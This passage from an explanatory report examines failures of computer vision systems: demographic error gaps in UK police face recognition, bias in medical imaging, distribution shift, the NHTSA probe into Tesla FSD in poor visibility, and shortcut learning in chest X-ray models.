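| Idemia, 2212 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Idemia, 2010 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 3.2% |

At similar overall error rates, Corsight's differential resembles Cognitec's, while Idemia's is much smaller. Idemia's false positives did not differ to a statistically significant degree between ethnic groups at either threshold. At a much higher threshold, which lowered its overall TPIR to 95%, the TPIR did differ significantly between groups, from 97.4% for Asian volunteers to 92.5% for Black volunteers.

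Some police deployments have used Corsight at a threshold of 55, where the laboratory also found no significant differences and judged the system equitable. This is weak evidence, because the test produced only seven false alerts at that threshold, from three people. The published rates imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. With so few people affected, the test could hardly have detected even a large difference. At a threshold of 50, ten people set off 21 false alerts. The rate was 2.7% for Black women and zero for white volunteers, and the variation between groups was significant.

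The verdict also depends on the size of the watchlist. At 50, the laboratory considered the system inequitable with 18,000 photos but equitable with 1,800, because the smaller watchlist would reduce the rate for Black women to below one false alert per 1,000 people. The ratio between the groups would be the same. The laboratory's definition of "equitable" therefore allows a large relative difference if the errors are rare enough, so it depends partly on a judgment about how much harm is acceptable.

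Location affected Corsight's miss rate at least as much as demographics did. At a threshold of 55, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) ranged from 84% to 93% across deployments, and from 86% to 94% across ethnic and gender groups. Essex Police paused deployments of its live system after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

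It is unclear whether Idemia has replaced Cognitec in searches of the national database. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational tests early in 2026. But according to CaraComp's summary, the police inspectorate's report of November 2026 describes an algorithm that is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This suggests that Cognitec's software was still in use for at least part of the inspection.

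Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the inspectorate told forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition and to search an image before closing an investigation. In a later inspection, it counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. It found that some officers had relied on matches without enough further checks, and that forces did not always record their searches. Without those records, nobody can measure whether false matches lead to more police action against some groups than others.

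### Why the rates differ

False negatives depend strongly on the photo. NIST gives the examples of a camera that underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, and a camera placed at the wrong height for very tall or short people. Better lighting and camera placement can reduce differences between groups without changing the software.

False positive rates differ between groups even with excellent photos, because the software gives strangers from some groups higher similarity scores than strangers from others. If the training set contains few older West African women, for example, the network may not learn to tell them apart well and can give two of them a high score. NIST's 2019 study offered some support for this explanation. Many algorithms had high false positive rates for East Asian faces, but some developed in China did not, perhaps because their developers had trained them on more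 East Asian faces.

A small difference in scores between groups can produce a large difference in their false positive rates. In the Corsight test, raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved the false positive rate. So if strangers in one group score 3.5 points higher than strangers in another, their false positive rate will be about twice as high. A difference of 14 points would make it about 16 times as high.

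The risk of a false match also depends on who is in the gallery. A young Black woman is most likely to be falsely matched to other young Black women, so her risk depends on how many of them the gallery contains. NIST therefore measures false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Random pairs would include many easy cases, such as an old man and a young woman, and would make the software look safer than it is for people searched against a gallery of similar faces.

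### One threshold or several

One proposed remedy is to give each group its own threshold. With Cognitec's algorithm, a threshold of 0.85 for Black women and 0.80 for white women would reduce the gap in their false positive rates from 9.8 percentage points to 1.1. The true positive identification rate would be 98.0% for Black women and 98.6% for white women, so neither group would see much loss of accuracy.

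To apply such a rule, the system would have to determine the race and sex of an unknown person, often from a poor image. *Gender Shades* found that software misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women most often, the group the rule is meant to protect. People of mixed heritage may not fit any category. The rule could also be unlawful, since British law generally forbids treating someone less favourably because of race, even with good intentions. A higher threshold for Black people would protect those in the database from false matches, but could make the police less likely to identify the attacker of a Black victim.

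The alternative to separate thresholds is a single threshold strict enough for the group with the most false positives. In the Cognitec test, using 0.85 for everyone would have given Black women the same protection as the separate thresholds, and lowered the TPIR for white women from 98.6% to 96.8%. Separate thresholds therefore offer only a small advantage on good photos. The police chiefs' dispute was about whether a single strict threshold also lowers the TPIR only slightly on the photos that officers actually have.

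### Patients whom medical models miss

The error rates of medical models can also differ between groups, and a false negative may delay treatment. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations* (Seyyed-Kalantari et al., 2021) measured under-diagnosis in models trained on three large public collections of chest X-rays. It defined under-diagnosis as the share of patients with a disease whom the model labelled as having no finding. In the American collections that recorded race or insurance type, rates were higher for Black patients and for those on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two disadvantaged groups often had even higher rates.

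The cause is disputed. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that differences in the data could produce the same pattern. Software had extracted the labels in these collections from radiologists' reports, and labeling errors may be more common for some groups. The groups also differed in age and in how common each disease was. If a model seems to miss more disease in one group, the cause may therefore be the model, the labels or a different mix of patients.

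Recent studies have found that differences in error rates between groups persist in newer models and are hard to remove permanently. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reduced these differences by changing how they trained their models. The correction worked on data from the original source but often failed on data from other hospitals. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared radiologists with general models trained on both images and text. The models under-diagnosed marginalised groups more than the radiologists did, and the differences were especially large for Black women.

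All of these studies depend on someone having recorded each patient's group. Hidden stratification occurs when a good average for a category conceals poor results on a subgroup that nobody has labelled. In the Cognitec results, for example, the combined rate of 5.5% would have concealed rates of 9.9% and 0.4% if the laboratory had not separated Black women from Black men.

In medicine, error rates can also differ between groups defined by something other than demographics, such as whether patients have already been treated. *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a model that looked for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat the condition. The probability that the model would score a random X-ray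 with the condition higher than a random one without it was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. The model was therefore less reliable for untreated patients, who had the most to gain from a diagnosis.

An audit by age, sex and race could miss this failure. The researchers found it because a radiologist suspected that drains mattered and went back to label them. Because this method takes expert time and a correct guess about which subgroup to examine, other researchers have built software that automatically searches for subgroups on which a model performs poorly.

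## Images unlike those the model was trained on

The test data in the collapsed-lung study included the untreated patients, so a radiologist could find them by adding labels. Other failures involve kinds of images that the developers never collected. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. It is one reason a model with an excellent test score can do badly in a new clinic or on a foggy road.

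### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe a collection of labelled images by the probability P(x, y) of meeting an image x together with its correct label y. This probability splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, but the correct label for any given image does not. For example, a car whose software was trained on images of sunny Californian roads may have to drive in snow. The correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian", but the images look different from those the network was trained on.

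In label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change, but each class looks the same as before. Suppose a model trained on chest X-rays, 30% of which showed pneumonia, gives a certain shadow a 50% chance of being pneumonia. The shadow multiplied the odds of pneumonia by 2.33, from 30:70 to 50:50. In a screening programme where only 1% of people have pneumonia, the same shadow raises the odds from 1:99 to 2.33:99, a probability of about 2.3%. The model will still report 50%, because it learned the 30% base rate during training.

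In concept shift, the relation P(y | x) changes, so the same image needs a different label. In September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on most streets with street lights from 30 to 20 miles per hour. A model that had learned to infer the limit from the look of a street would then have predicted the wrong limit for these streets, even though they looked the same.

Each kind needs a different remedy. Training on pictures of snow helps with the first. The arithmetic above can correct the second without retraining, if somebody knows the new base rate. The third requires new labels, and developers may not notice it by looking at new images, because those resemble the old ones. A move to another hospital can bring all three at once, because the new hospital may have a different scanner, a different share of sick patients, and radiologists who use a different threshold for calling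 an image abnormal.

### Why a network always gives an answer

A trained network is a fixed series of calculations that produces an output for any grid of numbers of the right size, whether the grid shows a face, a lamp post or random static.

Most classifiers end with a formula called softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and a photo of a teapot produces raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each of these powers, which gives 7.39, 1.65 and 1.11, and divides each result by the total. The output is 73% cat, 16% dog and 11% horse. The output can't include "none of these" unless the developers add that class and find training images for it.

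Face recognition has the same property. FaceNet scales every embedding to a length of 1, so every input gets a position on the surface of a sphere. The training loss only constrains the positions of faces, so a picture of a lamp post gets an arbitrary position, which could be close to that of somebody in the gallery.

Engineers therefore often run a separate check before the model, such as a face detector or a test of image quality. The check is usually a learned model too, with false positives (good images it rejects) and false negatives (bad images it accepts). Other, more general methods detect unfamiliar inputs. All of these methods depend on having a sensible way to handle the images that fail.

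### Faces outside the capture envelope

Face recognition works within limits on pose, lighting, expression, blur, resolution, compression and anything that covers the face. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, calls these limits a "capture envelope". They are wider than the rules for passport photos, which allow the head to turn or nod by only about 5 degrees.

Grother showed how wide the range of photos that face recognition can match has become. He put his 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search for it with other photos of himself. The photos that returned the portrait in first place with a high score included one with his head turned 90 degrees from the camera and another with it tilted up or down by 55 degrees. Three photos were still difficult: one returned the portrait in first place but with a weak match, one succeeded with only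 a single algorithm, which ranked the portrait 15th, and one did not return it in the top 50. Because all the photos are of one man, they show what is possible but not how often it happens. In a larger test, the face recognition vendor ROC (2024) reported that several algorithms ranked the right person first about 95% of the time when matching frontal mugshots with profile ones in a database of 1.6 million.

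Images unlike those in the training data usually cause misses, but Grother warned that they can also cause false matches. In his example, comparing a face image of 32 by 24 pixels with a larger picture of somebody else gave a high similarity score. The small image contains 768 pixels, while a typical network takes 112 by 112, or 12,544, so the software has to produce about sixteen pixels from each one it receives. False matches also became more common as heads turned further from the camera. Resolution has to be very low before it matters, since NIST found that recent algorithms remained highly accurate on mugshots only 96 pixels wide and compressed to 960 bytes.

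In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) reported a result that seems to contradict Grother's warning. They generated 50,000 artificial faces, which let them degrade the same face in small steps. They searched a gallery of 167 faces, chosen to resemble the US population, for 167 altered faces, 83 of which had an original in the gallery. They altered contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose or resolution, one at a time, and repeated the procedure 256 times. They used ArcFace, a well-known open-source algorithm, at the threshold its developers recommended.

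False negatives rose as the images got worse, most steeply with blur and low resolution. The highest false negative rate was about 20 times the highest false positive rate. False positives were most common when the images were close to their original quality, although low contrast and excessive brightness could also produce many. Cuellar and colleagues point out that investigators are also least likely to question a sharp image.

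Both findings can be true. Blur removes the details that make a face resemble any particular person, so it usually lowers the face's similarity scores against everyone in the gallery, and fewer strangers score above a fixed threshold. But a network's behaviour on extreme inputs depends partly on accidents of its training, so one product may rate a tiny face as unlike all the sharp ones while another rates it as similar to some of them. Image size alone cannot explain the difference, because Cuellar and colleagues shrank some faces to 1% of their original scale, about ten pixels across for a picture 1,024 pixels wide, and still found fewer false positives. Someone buying face recognition software would need to test that product on images of the quality it will receive.

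A match from a poor image can also be less trustworthy even when the false positive rate is lower. Suppose the police run 100 searches for people who are in the gallery and 100 for people who are not. With sharp images, the software returns 99 correct matches and 2 wrong ones, so 2% of the matches are wrong. With blurred images, it returns 10 correct matches and 1 wrong one. The false positive rate has halved, but the share of matches that are wrong has risen to 9%.

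The experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. The altered faces were copies of pictures in the gallery, so the experiment did not test the effects of ageing, a new hairstyle or a different camera. Cuellar and colleagues also conclude that even at its worst the software was more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, but a gallery of 167 faces cannot support that conclusion for databases of millions.

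How an operator can remedy a bad image depends on its cause. In *Face Recognition*, an earlier talk about border control, Grother (2024) separated faults of the camera and its surroundings from faults of the person's behaviour. A badly focused lens or a dark corridor spoils every picture until somebody fixes it, whereas a traveller who blinks or looks away can pose again. A detective with a blurred video of a robbery cannot go back to fix the camera or have the person pose again.

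### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Driver-assistance software also has to work with whatever images it gets, and in much less time. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. FSD senses the road ahead only with cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

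The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether this software works. It opened a preliminary investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened this phase, counts nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA is also examining six later incidents.

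The suspected defect is a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver properly. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's files showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The model that should have detected the vehicle therefore failed at the same time as the one that should have detected the poor image, which missed the problem or responded too late.

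If a degradation detector's threshold makes it too sensitive, it will warn drivers whenever the sun is low, and they may learn to ignore the warnings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for the detector's thresholds, its counts of true and false positives and negatives, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. It also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the number of misses.

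A correct warning helps only if the driver notices it. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA is asking why. The circumstances of the nine crashes suggest to the regulator that drivers may not have known that FSD was performing poorly, or that they were responsible for stepping in. NHTSA is also asking Tesla to justify its advertising, including the claim in a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

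Much of Tesla's side of the case is secret. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla asked to keep one entire response confidential. According to NHTSA, Tesla found that an updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla began developing that update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. In April 2025, Tesla told investors that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing the camera signal, eliminates the problem with glare.

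Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also defended removing radar. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk argued that ordinary radar adds more noise than useful information, and that cameras alone are therefore safer. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek, a trade publication openly critical of Tesla on this point, replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available.

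The document in Electrek's headline is an internal Tesla paper called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek infers that it almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss. That may be right, but the contents are not public and a title is weak evidence. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the letter's 24 requests, including the one about this document. The investigation was still open when NHTSA granted the extension in August. It is an engineering analysis, the last stage before the regulator closes a case or seeks a recall.

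There may have been more than nine such crashes, because Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data prevented it from identifying them all consistently. People also crash in fog and low sun, and comparing their crash rate with FSD's requires knowing how many miles FSD drove in those conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would allow a fairer comparison if it were also broken down by weather.

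More training can solve only part of the problem. A network trained on foggy images can learn to recognise a lorry in light fog. But if the sun overwhelms the camera's sensor, the image may contain no information about the lorry, and more training will not help. The car then needs a camera that works better in bright light, a different kind of sensor, or a lower speed.

### Eye clinics and pathology laboratories

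Google developed a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, from photos of the back of the eye. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system's check on image quality was so strict that it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, in the first six months.

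The nurses who took the photos were busy, and many had no room they could darken enough for patients' pupils to widen. The system could reject an image for a little blur or a dark patch. The patient then had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which could mean a long journey and lost wages.

Refusing to grade an image is safer than guessing, but an accuracy figure that covers only the graded images leaves out the refusals. If the model had correctly graded 95% of the images it accepted, only 75% of all the images would have received a correct grade.

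The same system did well on patients whose photos it could grade. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, and both had a specificity of about 95%. The unfamiliar conditions in Thai clinics seem to have reduced the system's usefulness more than the accuracy of its diagnoses.

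Images from different hospitals can also differ in ways that a quality check will not catch, because every image is clear. Pathology laboratories stain tissue with different dyes and scan it on different machines, which gives each laboratory's slides a recognisable look. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) measured how strongly this look affects ten large models that developers use as a starting point for diagnostic software, in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*.

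One study of ten pathology models examined which slides each model placed close together. For each slide, its robustness index counts the nearby slides that show the same tissue type but come from another hospital, and divides that by the number that come from the same hospital but show a different type. An index above 1 means that tissue type affects the placement more than the hospital does. Only one model exceeded 1, and only slightly. When software built on these models named the wrong cancer, it was often because the slide resembled slides of another cancer from the same hospital. The study did not measure how many patients would receive a wrong diagnosis, but it gives a reason to expect more errors when such a model is used at a new hospital. If a disease is more common in one hospital's slides, a model can also learn to associate that hospital's look with the disease.

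### What larger and more varied training has changed

Training on more varied images has made models much more robust. An early example was OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures and their captions on the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP with a network trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. The two were equally accurate on ImageNet's own test images, but CLIP was more accurate on other images of the same kinds of object.

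| Test images | Trained on ImageNet only | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet test | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New photos gathered by the same procedure | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects at unusual angles | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |

Face recognition has improved in a similar way. At a false match rate of one in a million, one developer's algorithms wrongly rejected 28% of true matches in 2017 and less than 0.2% in 2024, according to Grother. Newer algorithms also tolerate more change in a face. Grother compared two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2014 gave them a similarity score that 48% of pairs of strangers would reach. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave them scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach.

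It is less clear that models have learned to handle kinds of images absent from their training data. CLIP may do well on sketches because the internet is full of sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training similar models on web images after removing drawings, paintings and other non-photographic pictures. Much of the advantage on such pictures disappeared. This suggests that a large training set helps mainly by making fewer images unfamiliar, which benefits a user whose images are common online much more than one with an unusual microscope. That fits GPT-6 Astra's strength with ordinary objects and its weakness in microscopy.

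Smaller specialised models still lose accuracy when only the source of the images changes. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three networks, already pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise scenes such as beaches in aerial photos. They then tested the networks on two collections that other researchers had gathered independently, using only the scene types that the collections shared.

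| Network | First comparison: original source → new source | Second comparison: original source → new source |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% → 88.2% | 98.2% → 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7% → 91.0% | 98.4% → 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% → 93.3% | 98.8% → 91.5% |

The networks were almost equally accurate on the original source, so that test did little to predict how much their accuracy would differ on the new ones. Even ViT-B/16, which lost the least accuracy, made about seven times as many errors in the second comparison. These networks are small by 2026 standards and closer to what a drone can run on its own hardware, so the results do not show the limits of current technology. The collections also differ in several ways, including geography and camera, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences caused the errors.

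Grother lists very poor images, ageing over many years, children and injuries as the main remaining sources of missed matches in face recognition. Developers can collect more photos of children and of the same people decades apart, but this may not help when a face is only 32 pixels high, because the image may not contain the details that distinguish one person from another.

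## Models that rely on the wrong cue

A pathology model that associates one hospital's staining with cancer has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the model is meant to detect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates the problem with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the stars and moons, because it had learned their positions rather than their shapes.

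Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and fails on held-out ones. The stars-and-moons network passed its held-out test. Shortcut learning also differs from distribution shift, because the shortcut is in the model from the end of training and a shift in the data only exposes it. If stars had always stayed in their corners, the network would have made no errors. A shift can also cause errors in a model that has learned no shortcut, as fog can in a car's vision model.

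### Why training favours shortcuts

Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 chest X-rays for training, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Technicians at the first hospital put a round metal marker in the corner of each image, and those at the second use a square one. The first hospital treats most of the pneumonia patients, so 475 of the 500 sick patients have a round marker and 475 of the 500 healthy ones have a square marker. At other hospitals, each shape is equally common among sick and healthy patients.

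A model that uses only the marker correctly classifies 950 of the 1,000 training images, or 95%. It also scores about 95% on held-out images from the same two hospitals. At other hospitals, it correctly classifies about 250 of 500 sick patients and 250 of 500 healthy ones, or 50%, which is no better than chance.

Suppose the network could also learn to read the lungs, and this alone would give the right answer 85% of the time everywhere. A round marker multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 19 (95 to 5), and a suspicious shadow multiplies them by about 5.7 (85 to 15). If the two cues err independently, the best rule for the training data follows the marker whenever they conflict, because 19 is greater than 5.7, so the lungs affect only the model's confidence.

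| Model | Two training hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the marker | 95% | 50% |
| Reads only the lungs | 85% | 85% |
| Combines both in the way that best fits the training data | 95% | 50% |

Nothing in the training procedure favours the lungs over the marker. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and using the marker reduces it more than using the lungs does. Once the network has learned the marker, only 50 of the 1,000 images still produce large errors, which is too little to shift the weights much towards the lungs.

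A model can rely more on a shortcut than on the proper cue, even when the proper cue is perfectly reliable. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simplified linear model in which both cues predict every training label correctly. After long training, the model gives more weight to the cue with the stronger signal in the image, so a bright metal marker would count for more than a faint shadow.

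More images from the same two hospitals would not help, because the marker would still predict the correct label for 95% of them. Images from many hospitals would weaken the link between the marker and the label, but Geirhos and colleagues warn that even large, varied collections usually contain many shortcuts.

### Pneumonia and COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

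The AUC, also used in the chest-drain study, measures how reliably a model scores X-rays with the condition above those without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. A model trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on each training hospital separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

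The combined score was higher because the hospital an image came from helped predict whether it showed pneumonia. About nine in ten of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified it for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. Metal markers helped identify the hospital, but so did most of the image. On average, 36 of 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% confidence.

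To test whether the pneumonia models relied on this, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how they divided the cases between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
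| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the models' test score rose but their score in Indiana fell. This is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a cue, because the researchers changed only how the cases were divided. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

In 2020, many developers of COVID-19 models created a more extreme version of the problem by taking their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific articles and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The resulting models lost half of their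 predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images, whose positive and negative cases came from the same region, also did poorly on the first collection.

The researchers then edited images to find out which cues mattered. They swapped the letters or tokens that mark a patient's left or right side between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. Other tests suggested that the models could also use cloudiness in the lungs, a sign of disease, but DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of the performance to genuine signs of COVID-19.

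These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. The main harm was wasted effort. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models that a review found one year into the pandemic.

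Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect whether image sharpness or contrast alone separates positive from negative cases. The networks detected both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three supplied the positive images from Spain in DeGrave's study, so a collection can pass these checks and still contribute to a shortcut when developers combine it with another.

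### When a correlate is a legitimate cue

Such cases suggest a general argument that a model that uses a shortcut is unfit for use:

1. The model's output depends on a cue that is not part of the condition it should detect.
2. The link between the cue and the condition depends on local circumstances, such as which hospital admits the sickest patients.
3. Where those circumstances differ, the model makes more errors, and the held-out test gives no warning of them.
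4. A model whose errors can multiply without warning is unfit for high-stakes decisions.

The premise about local circumstances is the weakest, because some correlates are stable and experts use them too. Radiologists consider the patient's history when they interpret an X-ray, and people recognise a cow faster in a field than on a beach. DeGrave gives the example of a model that estimates a patient's age from an X-ray and raises the predicted probability of COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older people. He calls that shortcut "not wrong per se", though doctors would not expect it.

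Removing an informative cue can also make a model less accurate. Alavi trained a network to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four artificial cues, such as a coloured border, that each matched the label 95% of the time. The network was right on 99.2% of held-out pictures, but using the animals alone would have allowed an accuracy of only about 73%. If the cues predicted the label equally well wherever people used the network, removing them would make it much less accurate.

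A cue can be reliable across hospitals and still be useless for the decision the model is meant to support. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a model that relies on drains could pass external validation. In the chest-drain study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, so they dominated the overall score. The model's positive results were right 90% of the time for cases with drains and 60% for those without. In an emergency department, where a new patient has no drain yet, the model could even use the absence of a drain as evidence that the lung is healthy.

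A stable cue can also mislead a doctor who already accounts for it. Suppose old age doubles the odds of a disease. If the model's score already includes the effect of age and the doctor, not knowing this, adjusts for age too, the estimated odds go up fourfold instead of twofold.

The argument therefore rules out some models that use a correlate, but not all. It applies when the correlation may differ where the model will be used. A model can also be unfit when the cue is absent in the patients who most need a diagnosis, or when its users do not know that the cue affects the score. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so good results there do not prove that a model relies on signs of disease.

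### Equal test scores, different models

In the marker example, using the marker gave a better score than using the lungs. If both had given 95%, the held-out test could not have distinguished a model that used the lungs from one that used the marker. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. The equation x + y = 10 is similarly underspecified because it has many solutions.

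Arbitrary training details can determine which model developers get. One such detail is the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in such details, for tasks including object recognition and medical imaging. Models that scored nearly the same on held-out data behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to expose a suspected weakness.

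This variation between training runs distinguishes underspecification from a conflict in the data, where using the wrong cue improves the score. For example, doctors sometimes draw in ink around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. A model trained on such photos scores best by using the ink, because the doctor may have known things the photo does not show. Every well-trained model would learn this shortcut, so retraining with another seed would not help. In an underspecified problem, some of the models may be sound, but the held-out score does not show which.

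Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog photos and 20% of cat photos, and trained networks with five random starts on each of five random splits of the data. On test photos with the same pattern of watermarks, the average AUC was 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.006. When the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, the average fell to 0.79 and the standard deviation rose to 0.027. The watermark misled the networks in general, but some much more than others. Part of this spread comes from the different splits of the data rather than the random starts.

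Because of underspecification, a developer updating a model could retrain it on the same images, get the same test score and release a version that relies on different cues. However, results from D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers can steer training towards sound models without lowering the test score, at least when the images contain enough information to give the right answer.

### Answering without the picture

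Models that take both text and images can find shortcuts in the wording of a question. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2017) examined a popular collection of questions about photos. For questions that began "Do you see a", always answering "yes" was right 87% of the time, because people tended to ask about things in the photo. The researchers reduced this shortcut by pairing each question with two similar photos that required different answers.

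A simple way to find such shortcuts is to withhold the images. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on several benchmarks. Without seeing any images, Google's Gemini Pro correctly answered 42.9% of the questions in MMMU, a collection of university-level problems, well above the score for random guessing. Some questions needed only general knowledge, and others had probably appeared in the models' training data. A high score on such a benchmark therefore overstates how well a model interprets images. The test does not show that the model ignores images when it has them, and newer models may behave differently.

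A model can also score no better than guessing even when it has the picture, which is a warning for medical use. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* (2026) tested general models on chest X-rays from intensive care. On findings related to a collapsed lung, their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.50, which a model could achieve by giving the same answer every time. Experienced intensive care doctors scored 0.77 on good images and 0.99 on poor ones, though few of the patients had such findings. The study did not withhold the images, so it cannot show whether the models ignored them or misread them.

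### The limits of heat maps

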